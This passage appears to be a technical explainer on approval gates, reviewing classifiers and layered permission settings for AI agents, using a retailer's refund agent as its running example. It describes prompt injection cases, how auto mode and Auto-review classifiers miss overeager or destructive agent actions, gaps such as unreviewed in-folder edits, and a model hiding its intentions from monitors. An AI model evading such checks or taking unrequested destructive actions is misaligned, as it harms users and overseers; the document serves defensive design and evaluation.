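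Jing's system meets part of this requirement with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content changes. The gate records the hash of the file it judges, and the executor recalculates it just before running the file. With this second check, the system blocked 90.3% of the altered artefacts in the 313-case benchmark, up from 61.3%. Jing also tested seven altered files with real execution. Two of them deleted a decoy file before Jing added the check, and none of the seven ran afterwards.

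A hash of the call is not enough if the call refers to something that can change. Suppose the supervisor approves "refund this customer's latest order", and the customer places a $400 order before the program acts. The text of the call is the same, but the refund is now for $400. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) describes EffectGuard, a program that simulates the action first, asks for approval of the specific result and checks again immediately before execution that:

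effect about to occur ⊆ effect approved

In controlled tests on 1,377 proposals from real models, approvals tied to a tool, a session or a set of arguments let through an unsafe effect broader than the one approved in 7.8% of cases, while EffectGuard let through none. A cruder method, locking the approval to a snapshot of the data, was equally safe but also blocked harmless actions. Tools that accepted a specific item created far fewer opportunities for these unsafe effects than tools that accepted a reference whose target could change, so the refund tool should take an order number and never "latest".

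### One approval, one payment

An approval must also work only once. In Jing's benchmark, the system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and 100% after Jing made approvals single-use. In the results, each reuse had looked like an ordinary permitted action, so Jing found the fault only by using an approval a second time.

Agents often request the same action twice even when no attacker is involved. If the payment service pays the $180 but its reply gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the payment succeeded and may request it again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs in which the outcome of a high-risk action was unclear. The rate was 58.0% after a lost reply, 46.0% after a timeout and 24.0% after a delegation or restart.

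A single-use token does not prevent the second payment if the program simply issues a new token for the same approval. Xu and colleagues therefore keep a permanent record of the approval itself, identified by the exact action and the person's confirmation. For the refund, their method works as follows:

1. When the supervisor approves, the program creates one record with the status "issued". Any later request under the same confirmation finds this record instead of creating another.
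2. Before calling the payment service, the program changes the status to "prepared" in a single operation, so two copies of the agent cannot both proceed. It also attaches a fixed key to the payment.
3. If the reply gets lost, the program tries again with the same key. The payment service recognises the key and returns the earlier result without paying again.
4. Once the program has a receipt with that key, it changes the status to "committed".

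The supervisor can withdraw the approval until the second step. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process at different points, the method produced no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates did occur when a service ignored the key, so the retailer needs to confirm that its payment provider supports such keys. The method added about one millisecond per action.

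The program also has to recognise equivalent requests. If one call gives the amount as "180" and the next as "180.00", a simple text comparison treats them as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### Approvals that no longer hold

Facts can change between the supervisor's decision and the payment. The customer may accept a replacement machine, or the supervisor may notice a mistake and withdraw the approval. Santos-Grueiro's answer is commit-time authorization, which requires the service that makes the change to confirm the approval at the moment of the change. For the refund, the payment service would check that:

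- the approval is still in force
- the facts behind it, such as the state of the order, have not changed
- any earlier step it depends on is complete
- the payment is the exact one that the supervisor approved
- nobody has cancelled the task

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose one supervisor approves a refund, and the order then changes. A second supervisor approves the refund for the updated order but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately will find one approval that is still in force and another that matches the current order, so it will pay the refund. It shouldn't, because the first approval was for the old order and the second has been withdrawn.

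Models do not reliably detect such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions permitted the action only while the approval and its conditions held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
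| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

A notice helps the stronger models a great deal, but it can arrive too late. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, the model requested the final action before the notice could reach it. A service that checked approval and made the change in a single operation allowed no unauthorised actions, as its design guarantees.

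The retailer handles approvals and payments in separate services, so one operation cannot cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact payment, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. If the supervisor withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. The retailer should therefore make reservations expire within seconds, even if the approval lasts 30 minutes.

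### How well people review

Even a sound approval mechanism depends on the reviewer's attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

In a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

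The reviewing model blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the model allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than the model blocked alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the reviewing model the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the model blocked in the study, so readers can't tell how much of each one's catch rate came from blocking too many commands.

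The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better, refusing 45% of forbidden actions even with the short description. But their tasks were different, and half of the requests they reviewed were for forbidden actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

If the retailer's supervisors caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the threshold in the earlier calculation would rise from $100 to about $370. Supervisors who see 20 refunds a day, with the order beside each one, will probably catch a larger share, but the retailer needs to measure it.

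### How friction loosens the rules

People who get too many prompts also change their settings to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly equivalent to the first, because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

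Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

OpenAI found the same pattern internally. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of the company's own Codex users allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Others switched to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing.

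A policy that requires approval for too many actions can therefore be weaker than one that requires it for fewer. A supervisor at the retailer who cannot edit the policy may avoid the work another way, such as by approving the whole queue at once. The retailer should treat a growing number of broad exceptions, or a median decision time of two seconds, as a fault in the policy.

### Fewer prompts

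The simplest remedy is to make more actions safe enough to run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Instead, a reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. The agent then found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

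The retailer can do something similar without a reviewing model. If most database queries only check whether a parcel has left the warehouse, a tool limited to that check removes most of the approval requests for queries. If supervisors have approved every refund between $100 and $150 for six months, and a later audit finds those refunds were correct, the retailer can raise the approval threshold to $150.

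### Approving a plan

When reviewing a plan, a person makes one decision instead of many, while the purpose of the task is still clear. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single commands. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

A plan also has to limit what the agent does next. Suppose the maker of the coffee machine recalls it, and the agent proposes to refund 40 customers $180 each. A manager who approves "refund the affected customers" lets the agent decide who they are. If the plan lists the 40 orders, amounts and cards, the program can turn the plan into 40 single-use approvals, and a refund on any other order waits for a separate decision.

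### Staged review

An operator can also begin by reviewing everything and relax the review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Physician review | Minimum length |
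|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also can't relax the safety protocol alone, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change.

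The company Legion has stricter pass marks in its separate Utah pilot for prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests beforehand, and the pass mark is agreement on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a pass mark of 99%.

The retailer could use the same pattern for a new agent or a higher limit. Supervisors would approve the first 100 refunds in advance, check the next 400 within a week of payment, and then check a random sample of the rest. Refunds above a certain size should always need advance approval, because the retailer may not be able to recover a mistaken payment found in a later review.

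Small stages provide limited evidence about rare errors. If 3% of cases led to a serious error, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a reviewer who approves out of habit counts as agreeing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, and if reviewers approved requests at that rate without reading them, almost any system would pass a 95% agreement threshold. The retailer can test for habitual approval by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the supervisors' queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many they catch.

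## Letting a second model approve actions

A reviewing model can do much of the supervisor's work and decides within seconds. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, such a model caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, but it also makes mistakes.

The two main examples are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

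### Auto mode step by step

Claude Code applies its permission rules first and consults the reviewing model only about calls that the rules leave open.

1. A matching deny rule blocks the call, and an explicit ask rule sends it to a person.
2. Claude Code immediately runs tools that can't change anything, edits inside the project folder and calls that match a narrow allow rule. It sets aside broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
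3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the call. This includes most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. The first stage gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage receives the same input and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the session to manual approval. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so it ends.

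If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the call, so this control fails closed.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier that a bad action is safe, and the results of earlier calls, which could contain planted instructions. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

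Removing the results also removes information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public.

A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier also checks each task that the agent delegates to a subagent. Without that check, the classifier that monitors the subagent would treat the agent's own idea as a user's request.

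### Auto-review step by step

In Codex, the sandbox largely determines which actions need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the process:

1. The agent works inside its sandbox, where permitted actions run without review.
2. To do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a blocked website or write to another folder, the agent requests approval. Some calls to outside tools also need approval.
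3. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewing agent. This reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. After a refusal, the agent has to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.
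5. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

A user can approve one refused action for a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again.

Auto-review's reviewer has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes how more context helps a reviewer decide but increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection.

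### What an organisation can configure

Organisations adapt both reviewers by writing instructions in plain English. Anthropic supplies a fixed prompt that explains how to interpret commands and consent, and the organisation can add to four lists. If the retailer ran its refund agent under auto mode, the lists might contain these entries:

| List | Example entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `environment` | "The payment service and the order database are internal." | Defines which places the classifier trusts |
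| `hard_deny` | "Never send card details outside the company." | Blocks the action even if the user requests it |
| `soft_deny` | "Do not change an order after dispatch." | Blocks the action unless an exception applies or the user requests exactly that action |
| `allow` | "Staff may correct the address on a dispatched order." | Creates an exception to a `soft_deny` entry |

By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories connected to it. Anthropic suggests adding the company's code hosting and main internal services first, which removes the most common false denials.

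The exception for explicit requests suits a developer working on their own project. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting its shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The exception would be dangerous for the refund agent. If the retailer passed customers' messages to the classifier as the user's messages, a customer could override a soft block by asking for exactly the action it covers. An agent that serves the public should have its limits in `hard_deny` or, better, in ordinary deny rules, which apply before the classifier.

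Three details of the configuration can weaken it:

- A list that an organisation writes replaces the built-in one unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. Someone who adds a single rule to `soft_deny` without that entry discards every built-in soft block, including the one on production deployments.
- Claude Code combines the organisation's lists with each developer's. A developer's `allow` entry can therefore override the organisation's `soft_deny` entry.
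- Narrow allow rules still apply before the classifier, so a permitted command can run with a destructive argument. A setting called `classifyAllShell` sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, at the cost of some delay.

Auto-review uses a single policy text. An organisation can replace the section about its own circumstances, and its version takes precedence over a user's. If the reviewer receives too many harmless requests, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Granting access to one more folder, or adding a narrow rule for the command that runs the tests, can remove such requests.

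Companies that use auto mode also keep other controls. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the company's blog. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure.

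Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. That arrangement would suit the retailer, which already has supervisors on duty.

### Working through the error rates

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together, using the version of auto mode that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

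| Stages | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees. The first stage flagged about 850 of them, and the second released all but about 40. Since the second stage can only release calls the first has flagged, it reduces false denials but can release dangerous actions. An operator whose agent makes few but high-stakes calls could skip the second stage and send everything the first one flags to a person.

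The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions (9 misses), so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it excludes any that nobody noticed.

Most blocks will be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 calls were dangerous, a classifier with Anthropic's rates would block about 8 of them, miss about 2, and block 40 harmless calls. Five out of six blocks would be false denials, and an administrator who reviewed them might wrongly conclude that the classifier was useless.

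Even a low rate of false denials adds up over a long session. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false denial. An agent on a long task therefore needs to be able to continue after a block.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review received 720 and refused 7, or about 1%. Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 0.9% of a separate sample of real requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. On synthetic prompt injections, it missed 0.7% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8% when the test also included deletion and tampering. The researchers often agreed that the missed cases were too minor to block.

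These figures do not show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents and OpenAI's 9.7% from invented ones. The 0.9% figure also depends on treating users' approvals as correct, although users approve nearly everything.

### Outside tests and who arranged them

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

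Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the second set is better evidence that the changes work on new attacks. Neither company says in its account who paid for the pilot or which version of Claude Code it covered. Apollo Research also sells a monitoring product for agents.

Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

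| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Even without a reviewer, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds. Repeating one scenario ten times also provides less evidence than running ten different scenarios. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar new ones.

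Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model. It used its own browser connection instead of either company's product, so the tests did not include the safeguards built into those products. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the results.

When Anthropic published its results in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation that it resisted prompt injection. Late that month, he reported that an independent researcher had got past auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked the agent when it tried to stop the harmful program.

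### No guarantee

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model can write a request that looks harmless.

Anthropic responds by comparing auto mode with manual approval in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

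### Misunderstood consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history, which the request did not cover. Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the classifier's prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

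*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such ambiguity with 128 requests written so that the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Among the actions that reached the classifier, auto mode missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. The test also dates from April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo Research's pilot.

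An organisation can reduce this problem by making requests more specific before they reach the reviewer. If a customer asks the retailer to "sort out my order", the agent should ask whether they want a refund or a replacement. The customer's answer clarifies the request, but whether to grant it still depends on the retailer's policy.

### Actions the reviewer never receives

A reviewer model can block only the actions sent to it. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. With these edits counted, auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions. Auto-review has a similar gap because it never receives actions that the sandbox permits.

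Anthropic accepts the gap because developers can inspect and reverse project edits through version control. That reasoning holds for source code, but not for a file that changes a live system as soon as it is saved. Operators should keep such files outside the project folder or protect them with a deny rule.

After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safeguards. The new safeguards rely partly on another kind of monitor, which examines a whole sequence of actions. These monitors can reveal a pattern of individually harmless steps, including steps inside the sandbox.

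### Effects that the command does not reveal

A reviewer also can't always tell from a command what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the build instructions make it delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command and the conversation can't distinguish the two cases.

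Wu and colleagues built Caper, which first runs an agent's command in a sandbox without a network connection. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes remain and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

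The researchers compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code. Both used the same agent and the same reviewing model, neither from Anthropic, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product customers use. In one benchmark of 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. In a second benchmark, which hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

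The second benchmark paired each of its 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that used the same request and command. In a separate setup outside Claude Code, the researchers' reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when given only the text, but 1.0% when also given the observed effects. The team that designed Caper also designed this benchmark, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

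Caper can't test a payment this way because restoring the agent's files doesn't return the money. Instead, the retailer can have the payment service calculate the result of a refund without issuing it and send that result to the reviewer.

### Verdicts that change

Unlike a fixed rule, which gives the same verdict until someone edits it, a model can give different verdicts even when its settings stay the same. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 from a service, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded which model had answered each call.

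Anthropic also updates auto mode's built-in rules, and an organisation that includes `"$defaults"` receives those updates automatically. This can help because new versions may catch more attacks, and Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models are better at recognising risk and intention. An operator should request a specific model version if the supplier allows it, record which version answered, and rerun a fixed set of test cases after any change.

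### Combining a model with fixed rules

Fixed rules and models tend to miss different things. Yang tested this with 560 actions that a control should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and one reviewing model missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, the expected share that both would miss is:

0.134 × 0.105 ≈ 1.4%

The observed share was 1.3%. If their errors were independent, two reviewing models that each missed 10.5% of cases would both have missed the same 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. A second model often fails on the same cases as the first, so it provides less protection than its own score suggests.

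Adding more rules does not always help. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. The rules missed 52.9% of the cases least like those they were written for, and no attacker in this test adapted to the controls.

The rules came from *AgentTrust* (2026), which also tested adding a model to review every action the rules had not blocked. The miss rate fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Some false alarms were about ordinary work on test servers, because the model had no information about which servers were in live use. A list of trusted places, such as auto mode's `environment`, supplies this kind of information.

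### MetaPermit

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer a few set questions about each tool call, then uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a verdict. In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While reading Alice's transactions, the agent finds a planted note with instructions to send the money to Eve instead.

| Question for the model | Transfer to Eve | Transfer to Bob |
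|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear | Clear |
| How risky is the action? | High | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly | Directly |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | No | Yes |
| **Verdict from the fixed rules** | **Deny** | **Allow** |

The program checks nine rules in order and applies the first that matches. One denies any call whose arguments do not fit the request, which stops the transfer to Eve. The last rule denies everything else, and the program also denies the call if the model's answer is incomplete or badly formed. An auditor can see which answer led to a verdict, and an administrator can change a rule without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt.

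Ma and colleagues compared this design with a model that received the same information but decided directly. They ran both on samples of simulated tasks that contained planted instructions.

| Agent's model | Design | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.20% | 45.66% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Direct decision | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | MetaPermit | 0.00% | 29.25% |
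| Qwen3-235B | Direct decision | 0.25% | 12.75% |

MetaPermit's verdicts were also somewhat more consistent. Across 50 cases submitted 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for the direct decision. The model's full set of answers stayed the same in only 6% of cases, but the rules often turned different answers into the same verdict.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of fixed rules. MetaPermit's prompt defines every possible answer and warns that tool results may contain planted instructions, while the direct reviewer's prompt is only a few lines long. Better instructions might have improved the direct reviewer too.

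MetaPermit can also block a lot of legitimate work. In the full evaluation, Qwen3-235B completed 45.1% of simulated shopping tasks without a defence but only 9.3% with MetaPermit. The rules always treat the same answers the same way, but they cannot detect a wrong answer.

The retailer would need different questions, because MetaPermit trusts the person who makes the request. Ordinary code can check the amount, the order's owner and any earlier refunds against the retailer's records. The model would answer only questions that require interpretation, such as whether a customer's photo shows damage. A fixed rule could then approve refunds between $100 and $150 if the answer is "damage visible" and send every other refund above $100 to a supervisor. If a customer tricked the model with a false photo, the retailer could lose at most $150 on that refund, because the model's answer could not raise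 the limit.

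## Deciding who can set, lock and override the rules

A $500 refund limit works only if the right people control the setting. A developer might raise it to $5,000 for a test and forget to restore it, or a supervisor might turn off the approval gate on a busy afternoon. A configurable control therefore needs rules for who can set a value, who can change it, and which value applies when two people have set different ones.

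### Layers of settings

Agent products read their settings from several places, each under a different party's control. For the refund agent, the layers might be:

| Layer | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that makes the agent software | Built-in rules against leaking passwords |
| Organisation | The finance manager | Refuse refunds above $500 |
| Team | The head of customer service | Ask before refunds above $100 |
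| Project | The agent's developers | Offer four tools and no others |
| User | Each supervisor | Show the oldest requests first |
| Session | Whoever starts a single run | Turn off payments for a test |

The most specific layer should take precedence for preferences, because the person running a session knows what it needs. But for limits, the layer with the most authority should take precedence, or anyone could remove them by starting a session with different options.

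Claude Code uses both orders. As of October 2026, Anthropic lists its layers as follows, with the highest precedence first:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys and users cannot override
2. Settings that a user gives on the command line for one session
3. A developer's own settings for one project
4. Settings that a project's team shares through version control
5. A developer's own settings for all projects

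Below the managed settings, the more specific layer takes precedence. If a team's file specifies one model, a developer can choose another in a personal file for that project without affecting colleagues.

Lists are an exception because Claude Code combines them. If the organisation allows three commands and a developer's file allows two more, all five run without a prompt. Developers can therefore add to the organisation's allow list, but they can't override its ask and deny rules, because Claude Code checks those before any allow rule. An administrator can prevent additions to the allow list by setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every lower layer. It then also ignores stricter rules, such as a project's ban on reading its password files, unless the administrator copies them into the managed settings.

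### Defaults and requirements

An organisation can set defaults, which are starting values that users can change, and requirements, which are limits they cannot change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026 version) describes a separate file for each. Codex applies the organisation's defaults at launch, overriding even the user's command-line options. The user can change them during the session, but Codex restores them at the next launch. If a user's choice conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

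Suppose the retailer wants its developers to run Codex inside the sandbox. It must make the two sandboxed modes the only permitted values, since a developer can switch to full access after launch if the sandbox is only the default. The retailer has to state each requirement separately, because Codex does not restrict any setting that the requirements file omits.

Developers can override some managed settings. In Claude Code, a managed choice of model is only a default, so a developer can pick another model for a session. To lock the choice, an administrator has to use a different setting, `availableModels`. This matters to a team that has tested its prompts or its reviewing model's instructions with one model.

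A requirement may also leave a user's earlier choices in place. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators can prevent members from enabling a macOS feature called locked computer use, but the restriction does not stop the feature where a member has already enabled it.

### A ceiling that other layers can only lower

Millstone and colleagues built a proxy that filters both requests and responses and has a stricter scheme for sharing control. In their design, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, the party responsible for the data writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy, specific to each agent, can only narrow those permissions.

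The proxy combines the two policies in five steps:

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling. This identity does not come from the call's arguments, so the agent cannot choose a more generous policy.
2. The proxy treats the call as denied. Only a matching rule in the owner policy can make it eligible to proceed.
3. The proxy applies the restrictions from both policies and takes the strictest result. The possible results are "deny", "defer", which means wait for an outside decision, and "permit".
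4. It narrows the request in the same way. If the owner limits a query to 200 records and the agent's policy limits it to 50, the proxy returns at most 50.
5. It sends the request with the service's credential, which sets a final limit that neither policy can exceed.

For the set of actions that can actually happen, this gives:

actions possible ⊆ actions the owner permits ∩ actions the credential permits

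At the retailer, finance would own the payment data. Suppose its policy allows refunds of up to $100, requires a person's approval for larger ones up to $500, and denies the rest. Another team is testing a new agent, and its policy requires approval for refunds above $50 and denies those above $150. Someone on that team has also written a rule that allows refunds of up to $800.

| Refund | Finance's policy | Trial agent's policy | Result |
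|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | allow | No restriction | allow |
| $80 | allow | ask | ask |
| $180 | ask | deny | deny |
| $600 | deny | deny, despite the $800 rule | deny |

The $800 rule has no effect because an agent's policy cannot grant permissions. Even if the team deleted its other restrictions, finance's policy would still block the $600 refund.

Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order in which rules match does not affect the result and an agent's policy cannot allow more than the owner's. Both properties hold because the scheme always takes the strictest verdict, which is the same in any order and never looser than the others. The proof does not extend to rules that rewrite free text, such as masking anything that looks like a card number, because often neither of two rewrites is stricter than the other.

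The scheme depends on the proxy identifying the agent correctly. An agent without a registered policy gets everything the owner permits, so an agent would gain access if it could drop its identity. The proxy therefore blocks the call if it cannot identify the agent or load the policy. The owner also has to choose the right maximum, and no proof can show that the choice is right.

The ceiling reduces flexibility somewhat. If a customer deserves a $700 refund, neither the customer service team nor the supervisor who decides deferred calls can make an exception. Staff have to pay the refund by hand, or finance has to raise the limit. That inconvenience is worthwhile for a limit that rarely needs an exception. Finance should set a generous ceiling for the $100 approval threshold and let the team choose a lower figure.

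### How Codex combines policies

Codex applies the ceiling principle to shell commands. A command rule in an organisation's requirements may return "prompt" or "forbidden", but never "allow". In the January 2026 note introducing these rules, an OpenAI engineer explained that it made no sense to require that a command always be allowed. Codex combines the organisation's rules with the user's and applies the strictest result, so a user's rule can tighten the organisation's policy but not loosen it.

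Codex handles other requirements differently, combining their sources one field at a time. The requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, the company's device-management software or a system file on the machine, in that order of precedence. The highest-ranking source that sets a field determines its value. If the system file permits only the read-only sandbox and the cloud policy also permits writing to the workspace, the looser cloud value applies.

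An empty list counts as a value, so an administrator who deletes the last entry from the list of approved MCP servers disables every server. Deleting the whole list instead removes the restriction.

Policies for groups of users have their own scheme, which seems to have changed during 2026. According to the June documentation, Codex applied only the first group policy that matched a user. If the first policy restricted the sandbox and a later one required approvals, a user in both groups got only the sandbox restriction.

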